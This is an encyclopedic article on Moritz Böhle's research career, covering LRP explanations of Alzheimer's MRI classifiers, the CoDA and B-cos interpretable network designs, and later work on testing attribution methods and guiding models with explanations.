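# Moritz Böhle's research career, from explaining Alzheimer's classifiers to vision-language models

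## Physics, neuroscience and explaining Alzheimer's classifiers in Berlin, 2012 to 2019

Moritz Böhle is a German machine-learning researcher who studies how to make the outputs of neural networks explainable. His best-known work is the B-cos network of 2022, an image classifier whose computation also serves as the explanation of each output. He developed it during his doctorate at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken. He now works at Kyutai, a research lab in Paris, on models that handle images, speech and text.

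In 2019, Böhle and three colleagues in Berlin published his first paper on explaining neural networks. They trained an ordinary network to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans and applied an existing explanation method to it. The resulting pictures looked right, but they could not establish whether the pictures were accurate, and much of Böhle's later research starts from that problem.

### Education and early jobs

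Böhle trained as a physicist. According to a February 2024 curriculum vitae, Böhle completed a bachelor's degree at the Freie Universität Berlin in 2016, after spending a year of it at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The bachelor's thesis used simulations to compare theories of barrier crossing, the process by which a randomly jostled particle gets over an energy barrier. Böhle is also fourth of five authors on a 2018 article about this process in *The Journal of Chemical Physics*.

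In October 2016 he began a master's in computational neuroscience at the Bernstein Center for Computational Neuroscience, also in Berlin, and finished it in January 2019. He worked in software development at Tembit in 2012 and at Volkswagen Financial Services from October 2017 to May 2018. From May to December 2018 he did deep-learning research as a master's student at Audatic, a Berlin company. His master's thesis, from the end of that period, is about noise suppression and speech enhancement with deep learning, so the Alzheimer's study was a separate project. The journal received the study's manuscript on 27 February 2019, days before Böhle started his doctorate in Saarbrücken.

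### What counts as an explanation

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. A convolutional neural network does this in layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters across the image, or across the previous layer's output, and records how well each patch matches each filter. Pooling steps in between shrink the grid, so units in later layers cover larger areas of the image. The last layers turn these results into scores. The network learns its filters through training, which adjusts their weights until the scores agree with the labels. With hundreds of thousands of weights, the finished network can be accurate but hard to interpret. A doctor who gives it a brain scan gets a score, say 89% for Alzheimer's disease, without an explanation.

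Attribution methods are meant to explain a model's output by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. The scores can be laid over the image as colours to form a heatmap. In a brain scan, the parts are voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels.

Böhle's doctoral thesis, *Towards Designing Inherently Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2024), defines an explanation as a simplified representation of a model that faithfully describes some aspect of it and answers a specific question in a form people can easily understand. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computed. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training, for a model trained without regard to explaining it. An inherently interpretable model is designed so that a simplified and faithful description of its computation exists.

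An explanation can be faithful to a network and still answer the wrong question. The thesis gives the gradient as an example. The gradient measures how fast the output would change if each input value changed slightly, so it accurately describes the network's sensitivity to small changes. It doesn't show which features produced the score, and the 2019 study is based on this distinction.

### The 2019 study

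Böhle, Eitel, Martin Weygandt and Kerstin Ritter wrote *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2019) at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital. Researchers had already tried layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on EEG recordings and functional brain imaging. As far as the four knew, nobody had used it to explain a disease diagnosis from structural MRI, which shows anatomy.

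Böhle and Fabian Eitel share first authorship, and Böhle's personal web page lists them as equal contributors. According to the thesis, Böhle wrote most of the code, developed most of the experiments and evaluation procedures, and drafted most of the first submission. Eitel did most of the rewriting after peer review, prepared the code for release, and designed and ran the ablation studies, which test what happens when one component changes. They planned the study and reviewed the literature together.

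The data came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a public-private research database. The team used 969 scans, 475 from 193 patients and 494 from 151 healthy controls, with up to three scans per person. They classed people who scored above 0.5 on a standard dementia rating as patients and those who scored 0 as healthy. This excluded the doubtful cases in between, which made the task easier than the one a clinic faces. They warped every scan onto a common reference brain so that each voxel would correspond to roughly the same place in everyone.

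They divided the data by patient because two scans of the same brain a year apart look much alike, and a network trained on one could score well on the other by recognizing the person. The paper lists 797 scans for training, 100 for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop) and 172 for testing. These add up to 1,069, which is 100 more than the 969 scans in the dataset. The training and test scans alone add up to exactly 969, and the counts of patients and controls show the same discrepancy. The published sizes are consistent only if the validation set was taken from the training set, which would leave 697 scans for fitting the weights.

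The network was small, with four convolutional blocks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 filters followed by two fully connected layers. The last layer produced one score for "healthy" and one for "Alzheimer's". During training, the team randomly mirrored scans left to right and shifted them by up to two voxels, a common way to add variety to limited data. They stopped training when eight passes through the data brought no improvement on the validation set. The chosen version reached 91.00% accuracy on the validation scans and 87.96% on the test scans, which came from 60 people.

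### How LRP divides up a score

LRP starts at the output and works backwards. Suppose a unit j somewhere in the network has relevance Rⱼ. LRP divides that relevance among the units in the layer below that fed into j, and the shares must add up to Rⱼ. The total therefore stays constant from layer to layer until it reaches the voxels. Different versions of LRP divide the shares differently. Böhle and colleagues used the beta rule, under which unit i receives from unit j

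Rᵢ←ⱼ = [ (1 + β) · z⁺ᵢⱼ / z⁺ⱼ − β · z⁻ᵢⱼ / z⁻ⱼ ] · Rⱼ

Here z⁺ᵢⱼ and z⁻ᵢⱼ are the positive and negative input that i sent to j, and z⁺ⱼ and z⁻ⱼ are the sums of all positive and all negative inputs to j.

For example, suppose a unit with relevance 1 receives inputs of 3, 1 and −2. The positive inputs sum to 4 and the negative ones to −2. With β = 0, the second term vanishes and the three inputs get shares of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. With β = 1, the positive shares double to 1.5 and 0.5, and the negative input gets −1. The shares add up to 1 in both cases. β controls how much evidence against the diagnosis appears in the heatmap.

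Böhle and his co-authors chose β = 0 because early Alzheimer's disease can be very local. Units in later layers cover wide areas, so a small damaged structure often shares a unit with healthy surroundings. Tissue that resembles a healthy brain can lower the Alzheimer's score, and a larger β then reduces the relevance of the damaged structure in the same unit. They also tested β values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 to see how much the choice mattered.

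For comparison, they used guided backpropagation, a gradient method. It computes how the output would respond to a small change in each voxel, sets negative gradients to zero at certain layers on the way back, and displays the absolute values. According to the paper, guided backpropagation answers "Which change in voxels would change the outcome most?" and LRP answers "Why does this person have AD [Alzheimer's disease]?" The second question overstates what LRP explains, because LRP accounts for the network's score, and the network can be wrong about the person or right for a bad reason.

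### What the heatmaps showed

To turn the coloured voxels into numbers, the team overlaid a brain atlas and computed three measures for each region: the sum of relevance, the density (sum divided by the region's size) and the gain (the ratio to the same region in the average healthy person). The sum mostly tracked size, with white matter and the cerebellum ranking highest. The other two measures pointed to the temporal lobe, where Alzheimer's disease does much of its early damage. Density was highest in the parahippocampal gyrus and the entorhinal area, both next to the hippocampus, a structure central to memory. Gain was highest in the transverse temporal gyrus, then the hippocampus. Oddly, the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, ranked third for density, although it is not among the regions the team cites as known sites of the disease.

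LRP assigned far more relevance to patients than to healthy people, while guided backpropagation produced similar maps for both groups. Böhle and his co-authors count this in LRP's favour. But the contrast arises partly because they always propagated the Alzheimer's score. LRP conserves the total it starts with, so it has little relevance to distribute for a healthy person with a low score. Guided backpropagation has no such constraint. Its values were largest for misclassified scans, which is consistent with its being a measure of sensitivity, since small changes have more effect near the boundary between two labels.

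The maps also differed considerably between patients. Böhle and his co-authors compared the two confidently classified patients whose patterns differed most. In one, relevance was concentrated in the temporal lobe, around the hippocampus and amygdala, and in the other it was mainly in frontal areas and the superior temporal gyrus. They suggest that such "fingerprints" might correspond to stages or subtypes of the disease, but the study had no independent information on subtypes to check this against.

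Their best quantitative evidence concerns the hippocampus, which shrinks as the disease advances. Among correctly classified patients, LRP relevance in the hippocampus had a correlation of −0.560 with hippocampal volume, so smaller hippocampi tended to receive more relevance. For guided backpropagation, the correlation was 0.096, which was not significantly different from zero. The LRP correlation weakened to −0.361 at β = 1, which they took as support for β near 0.

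The correlation is evidence that the heatmaps follow anatomy, but it is moderate, accounting for about a third of the variation. Disease severity could also produce this correlation, because patients with smaller hippocampi may be more severely ill and have higher scores overall, and a higher score makes more relevance available to every region.

The first limitation the 2019 paper acknowledged was the lack of a ground truth. Nobody knew which voxels the network had relied on, so nobody could judge whether a heatmap was correct. The paper relied instead on prior knowledge that the disease affects the hippocampus, which made relevance there seem reasonable. As a future check, it proposed removing the supposedly important regions and retraining the network. Böhle later addressed the missing ground truth directly, using controlled tests in which some image regions cannot influence the output.

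Heatmaps also depend on the method and its settings. Böhle and his co-authors described theirs as relatively robust to β. This was true for the sum of relevance, where nine of the top ten regions stayed the same between β = 0 and β = 1, but only five did for density and three for gain. A heatmap also doesn't show whether a region mattered because of shrinkage, its shape or its combination with another region. If the network is badly trained, its heatmaps may have nothing to do with the disease. An atlas marks where the hippocampus lies in a reference brain, and it fits shrunken brains least well.

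### Later tests of Alzheimer's heatmaps

The link between hippocampal relevance and hippocampal volume held up in the first large follow-up, which came from a different group. In *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps* (2020), Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues trained on 663 scans, tested on 1,655 cases from three other samples, and found a correlation of about −0.86 between the two measures. The 2019 figure covers only correctly classified patients, so the two figures may not be directly comparable. Dyrba and colleagues credit Böhle and colleagues with pioneering LRP in neuroimaging. They also point out that the 2019 study had no patients with mild cognitive impairment, the stage before dementia, and no independent test sample. (Their overview lists 211 patients and 169 controls for the 2019 study, which counts the validation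 set twice.)

Other work found relevance in much the same places. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* reports high relevance in and around the hippocampus and temporal lobe in both women and men, and little in healthy people. *Explainable concept mappings of MRI* applied a descendant of LRP to another type of scan, from 117 patients and 219 controls, and its results were consistent with tissue studies.

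All of this supports the plausibility of the heatmaps, which is weaker than faithfulness. In the journal version of their paper, Dyrba and colleagues concede that relevance maps still have no ground truth. In *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2025) used a map from a large meta-analysis as a substitute and measured how much heatmaps from LRP and two other methods overlapped with it. Such a map shows where the disease changes the brain, but a network can classify well using only some of those changes, or something else entirely, and a faithful heatmap should then differ from the map.

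There is evidence that networks do use something else. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, trained the same small network on eight versions of 1,980 ADNI scans. In half of the versions they deleted everything outside the brain, a routine step called skull-stripping. In some they also reduced the image to black and white, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter. Skull-stripping raised accuracy from about 71% to 82%. Removing the contrast afterwards barely changed accuracy, which was still about 82% at the strictest threshold. LRP, with the same rule Böhle and colleagues had used, placed most of the relevance at the edge of the tissue.

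Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks use the brain's outline, which skull-stripping makes artificially sharp, and they call this a shortcut. The accuracy figures do not depend on LRP, so doubts about heatmaps do not weaken this part of the argument. The term "shortcut" is more debatable, because brains with Alzheimer's disease do shrink, and outline and volume carry information about that. The result should also be applied to the 2019 study only with caution. Tinauer and colleagues cite that study in support of skull-stripping, but its methods section does not describe this step.

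The most serious challenge comes from a group that includes Kerstin Ritter, the last author of the 2019 paper. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) built the missing ground truth from about 45,000 brain scans in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. They trained networks to predict quantities that depend on a single known region, such as a corrected measure of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. When they deleted that region from the scans as a check, the networks' predictive accuracy fell to almost nothing, so any relevance an explanation method assigned elsewhere had to be spurious.

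Under several standard rule sets, LRP highlighted broad patterns far outside the target region, often on both sides of the brain. SmoothGrad, a simple method that averages gradients over many slightly noisy copies of the input, located the targets reliably. On ordinary photographs, LRP did better than SmoothGrad. Siegel and colleagues infer that LRP's design suits images with sharp-edged objects and transfers badly to brain scans. They say that interpretations in earlier neuroimaging studies should be re-evaluated, and they cite the 2019 paper among the studies that use such methods.

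They did not test an Alzheimer's classifier, and the gradient method that did well was SmoothGrad, which the 2019 study had not tried. The result therefore does not refute any individual finding from 2019, but it does give less reason to trust them. The frontal pattern in one of the two contrasting patients might reflect a variant of the disease, or it might be an artefact of the kind Siegel and colleagues describe, and the heatmap alone is not enough to tell which.

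The hippocampal finding is stronger because it rests on a correlation with an independent measurement. However, Siegel and colleagues found that LRP did better on large, high-contrast shapes such as the fluid-filled ventricles. One arm of the ventricles runs alongside the hippocampus and widens as the hippocampus shrinks, so some of the relevance assigned to the hippocampus using an atlas may belong to the adjacent fluid.

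Tests of faithfulness have their own weaknesses. A common one deletes the regions that a heatmap marks as important and measures how far the classifier's score falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, found that the ranking of explanation methods depended on what replaced the deleted regions. It also warns against confusing clinical plausibility with faithfulness. In scans with malignant tumours, most of the methods that explain a specific diagnosis marked the lesion area, but their deletion-test scores differed substantially.

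## Building networks that explain themselves in Saarbrücken, from 2019

Böhle began his doctorate in March 2019 in Bernt Schiele's department at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken. Mario Fritz of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, also in Saarbrücken, was his second adviser. The three wrote the papers that introduced his two network designs, CoDA in 2021 and B-cos in 2022.

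In the Alzheimer's study, Böhle had applied LRP to a trained network and could not check the result. In Saarbrücken, he changed the network itself. In June 2022 he told CVPR Daily, the magazine of a large computer-vision conference, that the team had trained "a deep neural network that is already optimized for interpretability". On the B-cos project page, Böhle explains that ordinary training leaves a network free to solve its task in any way that works, which makes the solution hard to follow afterwards. If the designers restrict how the network can solve the task, they know enough about its method to describe it.

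### CoDA networks

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the products. Each product is that value's contribution, and together they make up the score exactly. Most image networks are closer to this than they look. Their usual non-linearity, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and passes positive ones on unchanged. For any one image, once it is clear which units are at zero, only multiplication and addition remain, and the network computes

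y = W(x)x + b(x)

Here x is the image, W(x) is a matrix that depends on the image, and b(x) is the combined effect of the bias terms, which are constants that the layers add. Writing the network this way doesn't make it interpretable, because W(x)x leaves out b(x), and W(x) usually looks like noise when drawn as a picture.

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, an oral presentation at the CVPR conference, designed a network without the b(x) term, whose W(x) resembles the patterns that decide the classification. Its building block computes its own weights from the input:

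w(x) = g(ABx + b), output = w(x)ᵀx

A and B are learned matrices, and b is a learned vector that affects the output only through the weights. The function g rescales the weights so that their length never exceeds 1. The output is the length of the weights times the length of the input times the cosine of the angle between them, so it can't exceed the length of the input. It reaches that limit only if the weights point in the same direction as the input. This creates the alignment pressure, because larger weights can't make up for poor alignment.

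The matrices squeeze the input through a small number of values, r, so a unit can reproduce only a few patterns. Without this limit, a unit could meet this pressure trivially by copying every input into its weights, but it would then respond equally well to everything. Böhle and his co-authors trained a unit with r = 3 to maximise its output on 3,072 noisy images of three handwritten digits, and the matrix AB came to encode the three digits without the noise. In a classifier, training raises the output for the correct class and lowers the others, so the units encode patterns that distinguish the classes.

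Stacking layers preserves the linear form. If the first layer computes a₁ = W₁(x)x and the second computes a₂ = W₂(a₁)a₁, then a₂ = W₂(a₁)W₁(x)x, and the two matrices multiply into one. The nine layers of the actual networks combine in the same way, so y = W(x)x exactly. To explain the score for "goldfinch", one multiplies the goldfinch row of W(x) value by value with the image. The resulting contribution map sums to the score.

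On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a small CoDA network reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for ResNet-56, a common conventional network. On the harder TinyImagenet, the best CoDA network reached 58.4%, above a VGG-16 with data augmentation (56.4%) but below a wide residual network (63.8%).

To test the maps, the team used what later papers call the grid pointing game. They joined nine images of different classes into a 3×3 grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for each class fell on the image of that class. Random attributions would score one ninth. CoDA's own maps scored higher than every post-hoc method the team applied to the same network. Stronger alignment pressure improved the maps further with little loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising the setting that controls this pressure from 10 to 1,000 lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 93.2%.

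The design did not scale well. An ordinary filter stores one weight per input value, while a CoDA unit uses a whole matrix to compute its weights and recomputes them for every image patch. Training took much longer than for conventional networks, and the team had no result for the full ImageNet dataset, the standard benchmark with 1,000 classes. On 100 of those classes, CoDA reached 76.5% accuracy. The journal version, *Optimising for Interpretability* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2021), extended the method to ImageNet by combining CoDA layers with conventional networks. The linear explanation of such a hybrid starts from an intermediate layer, so it does not cover the whole computation.

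### The B-cos transform

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, found a much cheaper way to create the same pressure. They went back to ordinary fixed weights, scaled to length 1, and multiplied the usual dot product by a power of the cosine:

B-cos(x; w) = wᵀx · |cos(x, w)|^(B−1)

With B = 1 this is a plain linear unit. Suppose B = 2 and the input has length 2. If the weights point in the same direction as the input, the cosine is 1 and the output is 2, as it would be for a linear unit. If the cosine is 0.5, a linear unit gives 1 and the B-cos unit gives 0.5. If the cosine is 0.1, the outputs are 0.2 and 0.02. Poorly aligned units therefore have little effect, and a higher B reduces it further.

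This changes which weights are best. A linear classifier's weights mark the boundary between two classes, so the best weights for one class depend on where the other lies. In a two-class example, Böhle and his co-authors kept one cluster of points in place and moved the other. The best linear weights changed, but at high B the best weights pointed at the fixed cluster both before and after the move, so they work as a kind of prototype of the class. The three acknowledge that an earlier paper had tried an equivalent operation with B = 2 to improve accuracy. Böhle and his co-authors used it for interpretability and on large-scale classification.

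The factor |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) is a number for any given input, so each layer is still a matrix times its input, and the layers collapse into y = W(x)x as in CoDA. A row of W(x) can also serve directly as a colour picture of the evidence for a class, but this depends on how the image is encoded. In the usual encoding, a black pixel is (0, 0, 0) and can't contribute to any score. Dark red (0.5, 0, 0) and bright red (1, 0, 0) point in the same direction, so direction alone doesn't determine a colour. Böhle and his co-authors added the inverted channels 1−r, 1−g and 1−b. Black then has a non-zero length and every colour has its own direction, so they can read colours off the aligned weights.

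The resulting colour pictures look like the object cut out of its background, although the method applies no mask to the original image. They show only pixels that contribute positively to the class; evidence against the class appears in the contribution maps.

The team converted a standard architecture by replacing its linear layers with B-cos layers and removing ReLU, max-pooling and batch normalisation. They then trained the converted network from scratch on ImageNet.

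| Architecture | Conventional accuracy | B-cos accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.3% |
| InceptionNet | 77.3% | 75.4% |

A longer training run brought the B-cos DenseNet-121 up to 74.4%, level with the conventional version. In the grid pointing game, the B-cos maps came close to a perfect score and did better than post-hoc methods applied to either the B-cos networks or the conventional originals. B-cos networks took up to 60% longer to train and run. On CIFAR-10, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 improved localisation but lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%.

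### Deeper networks and vision transformers

Böhle lists three talks on B-cos in his curriculum vitae: at MIT in December 2021, at a CVPR workshop in June 2022 and at a workshop in Tübingen in March 2023. The Tübingen talk was titled "Towards B-cos Deep Neural Networks as the new default". To become the default, B-cos had to work with the architectures people were adopting, above all vision transformers. These cut an image into patches and use a step called attention to determine how much each patch draws on every other. Böhle had told CVPR Daily that applying B-cos to transformers was the next project, and an early version of that work appeared as *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (2023).

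*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) gives the full account. Navdeeppal Singh joined the three original authors for this paper, which a leading journal accepted in 2024. They observed that attention already has the required form, since it multiplies the patches by a matrix that depends on the patches. They also brought back normalisation layers, which make deep networks easier to train, but removed their bias terms. In some small test networks that kept those terms, the biases accounted for most of the gap between the two top-scoring classes, which no contribution map would have shown.

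Under a standard training schedule, the B-cos ResNet-50 reached 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, 0.2 points below the conventional version, and the largest gap among the convolutional networks was 2.0 points. With much longer training, a B-cos ResNet-152 reached 80.2%, but it trailed its conventional counterpart by 2.1 points, and the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny trailed by 5.0. The gap for transformers depended heavily on size, at 10.3 points for the smallest and 0.7 for the largest. Putting four convolutional layers in front reduced these gaps to 5.3 and 0.1 points.

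Under the standard schedule, the convolutional networks had localisation scores between 85.6% and 93.4%. Integrated gradients, a popular post-hoc method, scored 26 to 49 points lower on the same networks. On an easier 2×2 grid, the transformers scored 70% to 75%, or about 87% with the convolutional layers in front.

### Converting networks that already exist

All of these networks had to be trained from scratch, which is impractical for the largest models. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) showed how to start from a trained conventional network instead. Böhle shares first authorship equally with Shreyash Arya and Sukrut Rao. He did the work in Saarbrücken but had moved to Kyutai by the time the paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference.

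Much of the conversion leaves the network's output unchanged. To accept six colour channels, the first layer uses half of each old weight for the original channel and minus half for the inverted one, which gives the same result on normalised images. The ReLUs stay, and the weights keep their original lengths because a normalisation layer directly after a B-cos layer cancels any rescaling. Arya and colleagues then change the output by setting B to 2 and deleting all bias terms, and fine-tune the network until it recovers. In a ResNet-18, localisation rose from 21.4% before conversion to 47.2% when they kept the biases and 87.6% when they removed them, with almost no difference in accuracy.

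Across twelve architectures, the converted networks were on average 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch. They reached those networks' accuracy 5.2 times as fast on average, and nine times as fast in the best case. These speedups are somewhat generous, because they count only fine-tuning and not the original training, which others had already done. The average also leaves out two large transformers that never matched the accuracy of their from-scratch versions. Five of the twelve converted networks beat the conventional originals, but they had extra training that the originals did not get. The strongest original, a ResNet-50 with 80.9% accuracy, fell to 77.3% after conversion.

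Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. The converted version lost some accuracy but could still classify images into categories it had not been specifically trained on. The maps explaining its actual image representation were diffuse. The team sharpened them by giving more weight to the parts of the image that best matched the caption, but the sharper maps no longer explain CLIP's normal output.

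Others took the method beyond image classification, as Böhle had hoped in the 2022 interview, mentioning language and audio. In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) converted BERT and two similar language models and used them to classify news topics, film reviews and hate speech. They set B to 1.5 and combined the conversion with training for the task. BERT's accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points on film reviews and by about one point on the other two tasks.

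Wang and colleagues made a language version of the grid test by joining text segments from different classes. B-cos explanations placed 87.9% of the positive attribution on the right segment for news and 77.6% for hate speech, ahead of every post-hoc method. They call their explanations consistently more faithful, but on film reviews one post-hoc method applied to ordinary BERT scored 71.3%, against 70.3% for B-cos. The models tested only classify text, so the results don't show that B-cos would work in a large model that generates it.

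*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) extends the B-cos approach to image generators, and *B-cos GNNs* (2026) extends it to networks that classify graphs such as molecules. The graph networks' explanations matched known structures in test graphs better than those of two post-hoc methods and one inherently interpretable method, with a modest loss of accuracy. The paper leaves larger real-world graphs, where nobody knows the right explanation, to future work.

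### What the linear summary leaves out

W(x) summarises a B-cos network faithfully in the sense that multiplying it by the image gives the network's scores exactly. Exactness alone proves little, because one can split any score exactly among the pixels, for instance in proportion to their squared values, without learning anything about the network. W(x) is more informative because it is the product of the matrices that the layers apply to that image.

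But those matrices also depend on the image, and the summary doesn't show how. For example, suppose the unit from before, with B = 2 and weights (1, 0), receives the input (1, 1.73), which has length 2. The cosine and the output are both 0.5. The contribution map assigns all of the output to the first value and none to the second, whose weight is zero. Yet if we delete the second value, the input aligns perfectly with the weights and the output doubles to 1. The map correctly shows where the score came from, but it doesn't predict how the score would change if the image were different. *SIC* (2025) argues that B-cos explanations satisfy six standard axioms for attribution methods, but it has to treat W(x) as fixed to do so.

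*Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) tested the effect of altering the pixels that an explanation marks as irrelevant, and found B-cos networks much less robust to this than its own method. This is a real limitation for anyone who reads B-cos explanation maps as a list of what the network needs. The same paper reports that B-cos training failed to converge on chest X-rays. The set-up seems to have been the problem, since others later trained B-cos networks on chest X-rays by starting from pre-trained weights.

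In transformers, the summary also omits why the network attended to particular patches, because it treats the attention pattern as fixed. It shows only what those patches contributed, and it leaves out the position codes added to each patch. Böhle and Singh acknowledge that this makes the explanation incomplete, though they found no harm to interpretability.

The high localisation scores also need some caution. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) point out that a grid of photographs is unlike anything in the training data, so a network may behave differently on it. As an alternative, they built a set of artificial birds with removable parts, and included birds with missing parts in the training images. Böhle and Singh had recognised the problem for transformers, which they ran over the grid one window at a time.

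Even a faithful map can be hard to read. Some of the networks in the 2023 paper gave every class a large positive score based on the edges of the image, then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The maps accurately highlighted the edges, which is of little use for understanding why a network predicted "dog". Böhle and Singh could have cleaned up the maps by subtracting the average over all classes. Under the motto "You get what you optimise for", they preferred to change the training targets so that networks would rely on positive evidence.

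In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with chest X-rays. They saw grid patterns all over the B-cos maps and judged the maps unsuitable for clinical use. The grids appear because some network layers shrink the image by keeping only every second value, which distorts fine detail, and W(x) reproduces the distortion. Blurring before shrinking removed the grids.

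On a pneumonia dataset, the fix roughly doubled the overlap between a ResNet-50's maps and the areas radiologists had marked, but only from 4.7% to about 10%. The share of positive evidence inside those areas fell slightly, from 24% to 20–21%. Schiele co-authored this study and Rao co-authored the language one, so much of the follow-up work, critical or favourable, comes from people close to the original group.

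## Testing and using explanations with Sukrut Rao and others, and the 2024 thesis

While developing CoDA and B-cos, Böhle also studied how to tell whether an explanation is faithful and how to use explanations to train better networks. His main collaborator was Sukrut Rao, another doctoral student in Schiele's group, who had studied computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology Hyderabad. They wrote six papers together, including the one on B-cosification.

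According to Böhle's thesis, in most of these collaborations he helped design the study and write the paper, while a colleague ran the experiments.

### Catching explanations that must be wrong

The Alzheimer's study had no ground truth for its heatmaps. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) addressed this problem by altering networks so that certain parts of an image could not affect a given score. An attribution method that assigns importance to those parts is wrong, whatever the network has learned. Rao ran all the experiments. Böhle contributed to the study design and the evaluation procedure, and they shared the writing equally.

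*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), an extended version, added deeper networks and LRP, and appeared in a journal in 2024. The tests score heatmaps as in the grid pointing game from the CoDA paper, but on 2×2 grids of photographs, where a random heatmap would score 25%. The tests have three settings, which differ in how much the photographs can influence each other's scores.

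In GridPG, the original game, the network processes the whole grid, so every photograph can affect every class score. If two photographs show dogs of different breeds, the network may count features of one dog as evidence for the other's breed. A heatmap that marks both dogs may then be faithful, so a low GridPG score doesn't show whether the problem is in the explanation method or the network.

DiFull, short for "fully disconnect", removes this ambiguity. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, so nothing outside a photograph can affect its score. The classification head is the last part of the network and turns features into scores. Rao and his co-authors also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners, to expose methods that mark anything resembling the class whether or not the network used it.

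DiPart disconnects the photographs only partially. Each has its own head, but the convolutional layers process the whole grid, so some information crosses the borders. This is closer to how a normal network works, and the results were similar to those for DiFull.

Grad-CAM, one of the most popular attribution methods, failed the DiFull test. It takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, gives each map a single weight by averaging its gradients over all positions, and adds up the weighted maps. Averaging discards where the network used each feature, so Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the repeated class, although only one could have affected the score. Three related methods that also use one weight per map had the same fault, but Layer-CAM, which weights each position separately, did not.

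RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the score changes, did poorly in all three settings. Its masks often cover parts of several photographs at once, and all of them then get the same credit.

Integrated gradients and the simpler input-times-gradient method passed DiFull almost perfectly because the gradient is zero wherever the network is disconnected. On GridPG, the same methods produced noisy pixel-level maps, with positive attribution nearly as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. Rao and colleagues therefore call DiFull a coarse sanity check that every faithful method should pass. It doesn't test whether the attribution within the correct photograph is accurate.

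The comparison also changed when they applied all methods at the same layer. Normally, Grad-CAM explains only the step from the last convolutional layer to the score, while integrated gradients traces the score back to the pixels, which is much harder. Both did about equally well on GridPG at the last layer, but Grad-CAM did badly at early layers. Much of its apparent advantage had come from explaining a smaller part of the network. On one network, VGG19, blurring the pixel-level maps from integrated gradients was enough to raise their score above that of Grad-CAM at the last layer.

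LRP, the method Böhle had used in Berlin, did best overall and scored highly at every depth, but the result depended heavily on the settings. The best version ignores negative contributions in the convolutional layers, as the β = 0 rule did in the Alzheimer's study. Ignoring them keeps positive relevance at the last layer positive down to the pixels, which helps the localisation score but leaves out part of what the network computes.

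LRP can also produce very different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Rao and colleagues showed that LRP can assign high relevance even to pixels that have no influence on the score if the network is suitably rewritten.

### Guiding networks with boxes

A heatmap can reveal that a network uses the wrong evidence, for instance that it counts a person in the picture as evidence for a bicycle. Model guidance tries to correct this by training the network on its explanations as well as its answers. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared several ways of doing so on VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday photographs that often contain more than one kind of object. The total loss, which training tries to minimise, was

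L = L_class + λ · L_loc

The first term penalises wrong labels, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises explanations that don't match the boxes people have drawn around objects. Böhle and Rao share first authorship and did most of the design and writing. Rao wrote the training code, and Böhle made most of the visualisations.

They proposed a new version of the second term, the Energy loss, which is the negative of the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box. If 60% of the positive attribution is inside, the loss is −0.6. An older alternative, the L₁ loss, compares the map with the box pixel by pixel and is lowest when the map fills the box evenly. A box around a bicycle also contains the road and sky visible through the frame, so the L₁ loss pushes the network to mark those too. The Energy loss is the same wherever in the box the positive attribution falls, so it does not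 push the network to use this background.

The Energy loss gave the best trade-off between classification and the share of attribution inside the boxes, while the L₁ loss was best for the overlap between map and box. Each loss did best on the measure it most resembles, so these results alone don't show which is better. Stronger evidence for the Energy loss comes from a separate check against exact object outlines, in which it concentrated more of the attribution on the object itself.

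B-cos networks responded best to pixel-level guidance. One B-cos network trained with the Energy loss placed 71.7% of its positive attribution inside the boxes, with an F1 score of 79.4%. (F1 measures classification quality, accounting for both false alarms and misses.) The best figure for a conventional network was 55.8%, with an F1 score of 69.0%.

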